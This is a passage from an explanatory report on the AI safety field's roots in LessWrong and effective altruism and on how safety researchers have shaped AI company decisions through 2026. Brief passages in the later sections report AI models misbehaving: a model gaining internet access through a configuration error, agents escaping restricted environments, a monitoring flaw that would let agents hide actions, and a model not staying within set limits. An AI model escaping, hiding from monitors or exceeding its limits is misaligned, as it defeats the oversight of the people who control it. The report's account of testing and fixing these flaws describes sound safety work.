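Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI safety researchers who came to the field through LessWrong or effective altruism (EA). The share was probably a large majority among those who entered before about 2020. It is probably much lower among people who publish safety research today, since only about 16% of the safety papers at leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 had a visible link to an established safety group, programme or funder. But people from the LessWrong community still run some of the field's main meeting places and help decide who gets funding.

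### From a mailing list to a profession

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The few people who worried about dangerous AI then met mainly on mailing lists. According to Transformer, a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that destroys everything people value because its only goal is to make paperclips.

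LessWrong opened in 2009, and Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning made up much of its early material. Many of today's prominent researchers say that his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and his writing on existential risk helped persuade them to join the field. MIRI later ran summer programmes through which keen readers could move from commenting on posts to working with the people who wrote them.

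Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the argument to people who had never visited the forum. Two years later, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

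EA donors paid for much of the next stage. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to help start Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. In 2017 it promised $30 million to OpenAI, which was a non-profit at the time. Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours was advising ambitious graduates to consider careers in AI safety.

In 2018 LessWrong's operators launched the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical work. To become a member, a researcher must gain "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say having a job in alignment is not enough. LessWrong is easier to join, but *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes a screening system there too, in which moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and established users' votes count for more.

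Jobs at AI companies developed alongside the forums. In the early 2010s, DeepMind could offer people interested in alignment more money and research time than a university. Transformer credits the same "doomer" writing with inspiring Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Large mentoring programmes such as MATS came later, and applications to MATS have risen about 20-fold in three years.

### People who moved from the forums into research

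Nonlinear, a group that supports AI safety projects, interviewed eleven people about how they had entered the field. Seven of their stories show how varied the routes were:

| Person | What drew them in | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Shovelain | Writing by Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list, from about 2003 | Abandoned a PhD for the Singularity Institute's fellows programme, then co-founded a research group |
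| Alex Turner | Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, then *Superintelligence* | Interned at Russell's centre and changed his PhD topic and supervisor |
| William Saunders | Rationalist and EA writing at college | Worked at Google, attended MIRI's summer programme and eventually joined OpenAI's alignment team |
| Stephen Casper | A university EA club and *Superintelligence* | Switched from biology to machine learning and started a PhD at MIT |
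| Ethan Perez | Careers advice from 80,000 Hours | Took a machine-learning PhD and moved towards safety during it |
| Ondrej Bajgar | A popular article about AI, then conferences he attended for IBM | Joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford and began a PhD |
| Vael Gates | An interest in computer models of human thought | Found Russell's centre and, through it, EA and AI safety |

All eleven knew about EA or rationalist ideas, and most were active in at least one of the two communities. This doesn't prove that the communities led all eleven to their careers. Gates discovered EA through an academic research centre, the reverse of the usual order, and Bajgar became worried while already working in the industry. Only three named *Superintelligence* as especially important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three named 80,000 Hours, so at most six of the eleven named either.

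Eleven is also a small number. Even if Nonlinear had picked its interviewees at random, all eleven could easily have known these ideas when only about 76% of the whole field did:

0.76^11 = about 0.05, or a 5% chance

Nonlinear did not pick its interviewees at random, and it also warns about survivorship bias. It interviewed nobody who had read the same books and forums, tried safety research and given up.

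### How a forum survey exaggerates the forum's role

The largest survey here had about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, published the results in 2024 in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The company found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a sister site for effective altruists.

Suppose we used such a survey to estimate how many researchers are regular forum readers. Let *p* be their true share of the field, and let *r* be how many times likelier they are than other researchers to see the survey and answer it. Then:

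Share of respondents who read the forums = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

If half of all researchers read the forums and readers are nine times as likely to respond, then 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 0.5) = 90% of respondents will be readers. If only 30% of researchers read them, the figure will be 79%. Nobody knows the real ratio of the response rates, *r*. Adding respondents doesn't remove the bias, because a sample of a thousand people from the same forum would be as skewed as a sample of a hundred.

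AE Studio's reward may have made this worse. It donated $40 for each eligible respondent, and the alignment researchers directed the money to organisations such as MATS and AI Safety Camp. People who already liked these programmes would have had more reason to respond than a university researcher who had never heard of them.

The respondents were still fairly varied, and included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. Much of the sample had therefore joined long after *Superintelligence* came out, when the field already had jobs and training programmes.

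AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists. About 80% of them called themselves politically progressive to some extent, compared with 55% of the alignment researchers. They also put more weight on compassion than the researchers did, and less on liberty. But AE Studio left people doing technical alignment work out of this sample, so comparing the two samples doesn't show how many people belong to both groups.

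The results also cast some doubt on the idea that effective altruists as a whole pushed the world towards AI safety. On average, the EA respondents rated AI risk 3.84 out of 5 as a promising cause, below global health and animal welfare, but they had expected the average to be 4.43. AE Studio thinks they may have based that guess on the priorities of big funders such as Coefficient Giving. Larger surveys have found more support for AI work, especially among the most committed effective altruists. If AE Studio is right, EA's role in building the field came more from a few donors and organisations than from the average member.

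### How the community keeps itself going

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how people in AI safety come to share beliefs about what is true and what matters, and how they pass those beliefs on. They argue that several overlapping groups interested in EA, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share both values and ways of producing knowledge.

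A summary from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four activities that Ahmed and her colleagues studied:

1. Online community-building: forums give newcomers people to talk to, and careers advisers direct them towards jobs.
2. Forecasting: members publish predictions about when powerful AI will arrive. A prediction that it will come soon can persuade researchers to change careers and donors to spend faster.
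3. Research papers: members turn shared worries into technical questions that others can work on.
4. Prize competitions: donors offer money for answers to questions that the community thinks important, which may attract people from outside it.

These activities can reinforce one another. A student might read an alarming forecast on a forum, ask a careers adviser what to do, enter a prize competition and later write a paper that someone else discusses on the forum. Saunders and Turner took somewhat similar paths, though neither account includes a prize.

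Funders still offer prizes. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, has a fund for research on corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction from people. By November 2026 the fund had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work and $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants (Manifund tracks these payments). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million to get frontier developers to inspect one another's safety arrangements.

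Ahmed and her colleagues make a good case that the community has effective ways to recruit people and spread its ideas. Their study is less useful for estimating the community's share of the profession, because they studied places where it was already active and would have seen little of safety researchers who used neither the forums nor the prizes. They also argue that members' jobs in companies, universities and policy groups "ensure" their continued input into debates about AI. Such jobs give members access, but we would need to examine particular decisions to find out whether anyone acted on their advice.

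### The divide between safety and ethics research

If safety researchers form a close community, we would expect them to work mostly with one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by looking at who writes papers with whom. They compared safety researchers with AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as biased algorithms and legal responsibility for harm caused by AI systems.

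The researchers started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Their main measure was homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself:

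Homophily = collaborations between authors on the same side ÷ all collaborations

Researchers in the same field accounted for 83.1% of collaborations. Judging from the separate figures for each field, that share would have been about 51% if authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. So ethics researchers also keep largely to themselves.

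Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. This seems to be a mistake, because 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, meaning they had used both safety and ethics terms. Someone who had worked only on safety also could not have written a paper with someone who had worked only on ethics, since the shared paper would have made at least one of them a mixed author. The percentages seem to add up only if the calculation assigns mixed authors to the side they lean towards.

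Another reason to think 83.1% overstates the divide is that when two people write a safety paper together, it makes both look more like safety researchers. Some of the similarity between collaborators therefore comes from the collaboration itself, and this effect could be large for authors with only two papers.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaborators between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The whole network depends on a few prolific authors, so most of this dependence has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. The evidence that the two fields are far apart in the network is somewhat better, since chains of up to five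 collaborations connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

None of these numbers measures how many people came from EA or LessWrong. Someone who wrote every paper with other safety researchers could have spent a whole career in a university department and never visited a forum. The study also leaves out blog posts and papers that no conference had accepted, where much of the forum community's research appears.

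### Where the forum community still makes decisions

The clearest current example is Lightcone Commons, a system for distributing donations. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, announced it in July 2026. He first expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the opening round, but by November the organisers expected about $45 million.

Fifteen evaluators recommend which projects should get the money. They include Yudkowsky, MIRI's president Nate Soares, Habryka, former OpenAI employee Richard Ngo, and the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, who have written for rationalist readers for many years. People closely associated with LessWrong therefore have a large say in the recommendations.

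Donors make the final decisions, though. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka explains that each donor ranks the projects or evaluators they want to fund and says how much they would give each. The software then divides the cost in proportion to the donors' budgets. Suppose one donor has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, and another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first donor pays about $66,700 and the second about $33,300. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

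Donors can choose projects without the evaluators, but this takes more time. Habryka recommends that donors spend about 50 hours if they choose projects themselves, and about 10 if they only decide which evaluators to trust. Busy donors therefore have a strong reason to delegate, which gives evaluators power even though they can't spend anything without a donor's agreement. Evaluators can't block one another's recommendations, so an unpopular project can be funded if one evaluator supports it and a donor agrees.

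By 1 November the organisers had not published a list of grants. Manifold Markets, a company that lets people bet on future events, said the donors had agreed to give it $275,000.

The $45 million is about 2.4% of what Manifund expects its listed funders to give in 2026. Habryka's team also helped build the software behind SFF's grant rounds, but adding all of SFF's expected giving raises the share to only about 6%. Most of the rest passes through other organisations, above all Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, says that EA dominates the AI safety ecosystem. EA therefore has much more influence over the money than LessWrong does, although the two communities share many members.

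### Newcomers and new labels

Universities and government bodies employed about 29% of the people in Stephen McAleese's 2025 count of the field, but some of their staff come from the forum community. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR grew, and later became head of safety at the US government's testing centre. Classifying him only by his current employer would make him a government official and miss his connection to the community.

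The share of conference papers linked to an established safety group has fallen, which is better evidence that outsiders have entered the field. But this share doesn't measure how many researchers came from LessWrong or effective altruism, because a researcher at an ordinary university might read LessWrong every day without mentioning it in a paper.

Security specialists have joined the work too. Roytburg and Miller treat AI security, which deals with attacks on present-day systems, as related to safety. A security expert can test whether a model will help a criminal hack a bank without accepting any of Yudkowsky's arguments about extinction. The same test might be useful to people who do accept them, so the two groups can work together.

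Some long-standing members have also stopped calling themselves effective altruists and now often say only that they work on AI safety. Some local EA groups have taken more neutral names, and 80,000 Hours, which once compared many causes, now concentrates on AI. A survey could therefore find fewer researchers who identify as effective altruists even if nobody had entered or left the field.

People in AI safety have ordinary reasons to drop the effective altruist label. Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall damaged the movement's reputation, and someone who wants allies in government may not want to start by defending a whole moral philosophy. Some effective altruists worry that newer recruits will lose sight of the original aim of doing the most good. If that happened, the movement would have paid to build a profession that no longer shared its priorities.

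### Is the field insular, or did universities neglect it?

Critics say the field's common origins make it too easy for members to agree with one another. Many researchers live in the same few cities and share offices, friends and donors. When Alex Altair, an independent researcher, was choosing people for a new team, he found it much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Choosing acquaintances saves time, but it makes it harder for good researchers outside the network to get in.

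Insularity was one of the main complaints of the 17 safety experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Some of AE Studio's respondents also called the community small, insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers. These complaints are more convincing because they come from insiders, who have little reason to invent them. But they don't show that the community's conclusions are wrong.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called a recent surge of interest in one branch of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some specialists in language processing also complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with established academic conferences. If a few people can draw many researchers into one subject, they can also spread their mistakes.

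A group of researchers raised a similar concern about studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its users or developers. They compared these studies with research from about 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language, in which scientists hoping for a particular answer read too much into the animals' behaviour. They thought a small, overlapping set of authors already worried about rogue AI could make the same mistake. They take the danger seriously and want stricter experiments.

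Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations properly. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%, and only one person judged them. The study had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, so we can't tell whether alignment researchers check one another's work less than other AI researchers do.

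The field's defenders reply that universities left it little choice. For years most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Only 39% of the 97 AI researchers Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment. People who wanted to work on it needed somewhere to discuss their ideas and someone to pay them, so they built forums and turned to EA donors.

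Academic publishing was also slow. Even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, says three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. An online post can get expert criticism within a day, although most of the critics will come from the same community as the author. Universities also struggle to afford the computing power for the largest experiments.

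These explain well why the early field developed outside universities, but they are a weaker defence of staying apart now. David Krueger, the AI professor in Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers gave him in 2023 for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. Some said they were too busy, which is the only reason of the three that has much to do with the speed of AI progress. Others said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, or that they didn't know how to write such papers.

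Academic interest has since grown a great deal. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. Alignment researchers had few readers outside the community's own websites in 2010, but those who publish only there today pass up a large audience, including many people who could find mistakes that friends and colleagues have missed.

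## Do safety researchers change what AI companies do?

Safety researchers have changed some decisions at AI companies, mostly in 2026, and mostly when other staff or a recent security incident strengthened their case. There is much less evidence that they can stop a company from doing what its executives want to do. To judge each case, we need to know what the researchers wanted, what the company did, and what else could explain its decision. Much of what outsiders know about these disputes comes from leaked messages and unnamed employees.

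### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid". Ilya Sutskever, a board member and OpenAI's chief scientist, led the push to remove him, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever also co-led Superalignment, a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The board ran a non-profit that controlled the company, so its members had more formal power over a frontier developer than safety researchers usually have.

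Altman was back five days later. More than 730 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for a new research team at Microsoft (Allwork.Space, 2023). The threat was credible because AI talent was in high demand, Fortune (2023) noted, and Microsoft's chief executive had said publicly that Altman and his colleagues would join the company. Investors also wanted Altman back. Even Sutskever signed the employees' letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*.

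It isn't clear that the directors were trying to make OpenAI safer. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for part of that week, said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The directors explained their decision badly, which may have lost them support among staff. Employees also held shares that would have lost much of their value if most of the company had quit.

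So the crisis is weak evidence about how a company would respond to a well-explained safety decision. It is better evidence about the limits of formal power, because the directors had the right to choose the chief executive but couldn't enforce their choice. Their attempt probably also backfired, since three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board, while he returned with the support of nearly all the staff.

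### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to solve the main technical problems of controlling very capable AI within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of its computing power. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

When Leike left OpenAI, he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced her departure the same month, suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions among its staff.

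The board crisis may explain part of this. Sutskever had tried to remove his boss and failed, so he might have left even if OpenAI had given his team all it asked for. Chips were also scarce, and OpenAI needed them to serve ChatGPT's customers too. But OpenAI had publicly promised a specific figure, and the researchers still had no way to enforce it. OpenAI kept some alignment researchers in other teams, so the work did not end when it dissolved Superalignment.

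### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

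*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that some of the researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit earlier that month. They may have hoped to make the companies more cautious, but their departures did not save the pledge.

The change is better evidence of how strong competition is than of a defeat for safety researchers, because several of Anthropic's founders are safety researchers. The people running the company had worried about dangerous AI for years, and they still decided that they couldn't keep a promise they had made less than three years earlier. Some of them may have thought that pausing alone would let a less careful company take the lead.

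### Greg Brockman withdraws a donation

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to the super PAC Leading the Future, which expected another $25 million from them in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that some OpenAI employees criticised the 2025 donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

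At a meeting in May, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's links with the group, one of them told Transformer (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Staff also warned on the company's Slack that the affair was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented colleagues to Anthropic, according to leaked messages published by Semafor and summarised in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026).

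Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a preview of a blog post on 1 June. In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told employees he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He said he felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction for people at the company.

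The word "forced" in Lovely's headline may be too strong. The super PAC had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, so the money was already late when employees confronted Lehane. Brockman also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and he may have had doubts of his own. But in his message to employees he mentioned their discomfort directly, which is unusually good evidence that they affected his decision. Their pressure was probably a large part of the reason, but not all of it.

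The super PAC remained well funded after the protest. It kept the first $25 million and had also received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In July, a group of OpenAI employees said they would pool a little over $200,000 for a rival super PAC. Brockman's $25 million is about 125 times as much, so they probably still achieved far more by protesting than by donating.

The same employees had objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the following weeks, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, Transformer reported. The protesters in both disputes included engineers and other technical staff, so safety researchers shouldn't get all the credit.

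### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It adds that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

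The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 soon afterwards. Glass.ai had found only 373 safety staff at four frontier developers, so even if all of them signed, about two-thirds of the first-day signatories were other people. The letter also covered companies outside that count, such as Meta, and the count may be too low. But worry about losing control of AI had clearly spread well beyond the safety teams.

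OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. In an interview on the day it came out, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment.

It is hard to tell who influenced whom, because many of the people employees might have wanted to persuade had signed the letter themselves, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI had also disclosed a serious security incident the week before, which gave Altman a separate reason to talk about slowing down.

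Endorsing the letter also required little of the companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called it the most important open letter in years, pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it calls for a way to slow down later, not a slowdown now. People who disagreed about the danger could therefore sign it together. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

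The letter is good evidence of what AI company employees believe but weak evidence that they changed their employers' plans. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, which has led to a separate argument about whether it was orchestrated.

### The pauses of 2026

From August onwards, OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their own work:

| Announced | Company | What it paused or delayed | For how long | What came before |
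|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks | A security incident in July |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks | Incidents it disclosed in July |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model gained internet access it wasn't meant to have |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Poor results in internal safety tests |
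| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

In August OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until the 28th, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Some researchers wanted much more than this. More than two dozen people told Axios that researchers and executives disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Several employees doubted that managers took safety seriously. Amodei has ruled out a general halt for now, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Employees who wanted training to stop therefore got short delays, while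 those who wanted better safeguards before training continued got much of what they asked for.

Researchers' most direct effect seems to have been on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI halted the model's release over safety concerns "voiced by its researchers", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. Although any company might hesitate to sell such a product, even if none of its staff worried about human extinction, somebody had to run the tests, recognise the problem and convince the executives it was serious enough to give up a planned launch.

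### What else could explain the pauses?

Security incidents best explain the timing of the August and September training pauses. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models almost as soon as one of them used a configuration error to get onto the internet. It resumed on 1 October after fixing the weaknesses it had found, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Researchers had warned about this kind of behaviour for years without getting such a pause.

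Companies can respond to the same incident in different ways, though. OpenAI could have fixed one error and carried on, but it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found several more ways out. Earlier in the year, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. If it has, outside safety researchers led OpenAI to fix a specific problem it might otherwise have missed.

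Legal risk probably mattered as well. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue. A company that kept training the same systems without new precautions would find it harder to claim that it had been careful. Legal risk explains OpenAI's tighter security much better than it explains Anthropic's November delay.

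Government attention had been growing since June, when the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model set off a dispute in Washington. Members of both parties asked for more information, and one congressman began preparing a bill to require testing of frontier models. But *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, published in Transformer, gave Congress little chance of acting before the November elections. President Trump was calling for faster development, so the companies had little reason to expect the White House to punish them for going too fast. A voluntary pause could still improve their standing with lawmakers, though. Amodei announced the November delay in an essay that also asked for new laws, and his request was more convincing because his company was giving something up.

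Planned share sales could make a company more cautious or less. A serious incident just before a listing could frighten investors, but so could a late product. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described OpenAI in August as retooling its leadership ahead of an expected listing. Brockman was building a team that he hoped would take OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses, and either a damaging incident or a long pause could have made that harder.

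Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its stock market listing raised $81 billion, so the announcement couldn't reduce the proceeds. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they didn't punish the company for it.

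The November delay is therefore the best evidence that people who worry about safety can slow a company down without an emergency. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if progress by January isn't good enough. But he is both the chief executive and a former safety researcher, so we can't tell whether his employees persuaded him or he would have done the same without them. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so no such promise required it to delay training.

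A six-week delay is a larger concession than it sounds. Amodei says that American companies are usually only a few months apart and 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of Anthropic's lead over Chinese companies. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay now holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

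### Why companies listen to researchers

Very few people can build frontier models, and companies pay a great deal to keep them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, their employer would want to negotiate regardless of the law. The essay urges safety-minded staff to organise, and suggests that unions at different companies could agree to refuse the same dangerous work. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a risky design before Anthropic did, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff to refuse too. Such a deal would attract less antitrust scrutiny than one between the companies. Nobody has yet shown that this would work at a frontier developer.

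A threat to resign works only if the company needs the people making it. OpenAI could not function without the 730 employees who threatened to leave in 2023, but it could keep releasing products after Superalignment's leaders resigned. Losing safety staff may even help a company move faster in the short run. Safety researchers therefore probably have more power when engineers who build the products join them, as happened over Brockman's donation.

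Researchers can also damage a company's reputation because the public tends to believe insiders. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His message had more than 100 million views in a day, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Within days, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. The essay was long, so he had probably started it before Coxon resigned, and the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon influenced him.

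Some researchers also have a formal role in deciding when to release a model. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews test results and advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. Executives then decide whether to release the model, although a committee of OpenAI's board can delay it.

### What limits their power

Many employees own shares in the company they want to slow down. A delay that lets a rival overtake could cost them a lot of money, and leaving early can mean giving up shares they haven't yet earned. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also threatened to take away shares that departing staff already owned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this condition after Vox revealed it, so publicity helped former employees regain some freedom to speak.

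Managers can also fire people who cause trouble. In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Even if OpenAI had good grounds, colleagues who don't know the details may keep quiet.

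Competition limits executives as well as researchers. A chief executive who agrees with every warning may still think that pausing alone would achieve nothing, which is why *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments for help. But executives who never wanted to pause can conveniently make the same argument, and employees have no easy way to tell who is sincere.

### Did safety researchers speed AI up?

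Some critics think the field's largest effect on AI companies was to help create two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, despite fears within the field of a race to build powerful AI. Early warnings about dangerous AI may have helped to inspire OpenAI, and Coefficient Giving helped to fund it. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models.

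Safety researchers also helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI to behave as people want. It has three main steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. Developers train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

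Paul Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three colleagues published an influential version in 2017. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without writing down a rule for what counts as a good one. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

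RLHF, a technique for making AI do what people want, made a small model more useful than one over 100 times its size. It also made AI much easier to sell. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which "kick-started an AI arms race" when it came out in 2022, according to Fortune (2024).

Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that companies had other ways to get much of the same benefit, such as training a model to imitate good answers written by people, which he thought worked nearly as well. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress more sudden when they found out what it could do. His third argument was that researchers needed to solve the easy problems of controlling AI before they could work productively on the hard ones.

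He has an interest in defending his own work, but the first argument is fairly convincing, because developers wanted obedient chatbots for commercial reasons and would surely have looked for another method. It is less convincing as a defence of founding OpenAI. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but had not released it to the public, so OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT probably started the race earlier. Others would have built such systems eventually, and nobody knows whether OpenAI's founders brought the race forward by months or years.

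If they brought it forward by one year, the whole industry would need almost nine delays as long as Anthropic's to make up for it. But the critics would also have to give safety researchers some credit for their work inside these companies, including the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Without safety-minded founders, the same models might have come later from companies that tested them less.

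Anthropic's existence also gives researchers more power in some disputes and less in others. Anthropic would hire people who left OpenAI, so OpenAI employees could credibly warn that colleagues would leave over Brockman's donation. But Anthropic is also the rival that OpenAI most wants to beat, which gives OpenAI's managers a reason to refuse when employees ask them to slow down.

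## Have safety advocates changed public debate and the law?

Safety advocates have helped put catastrophic AI risk on governments' agendas and pass laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They have had much less success with proposals to stop companies from building or releasing dangerous models. By early December 2026, Congress had several such proposals before it but had passed none, and the British government had declined to support a ban on superintelligence.

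### The open letters of 2023

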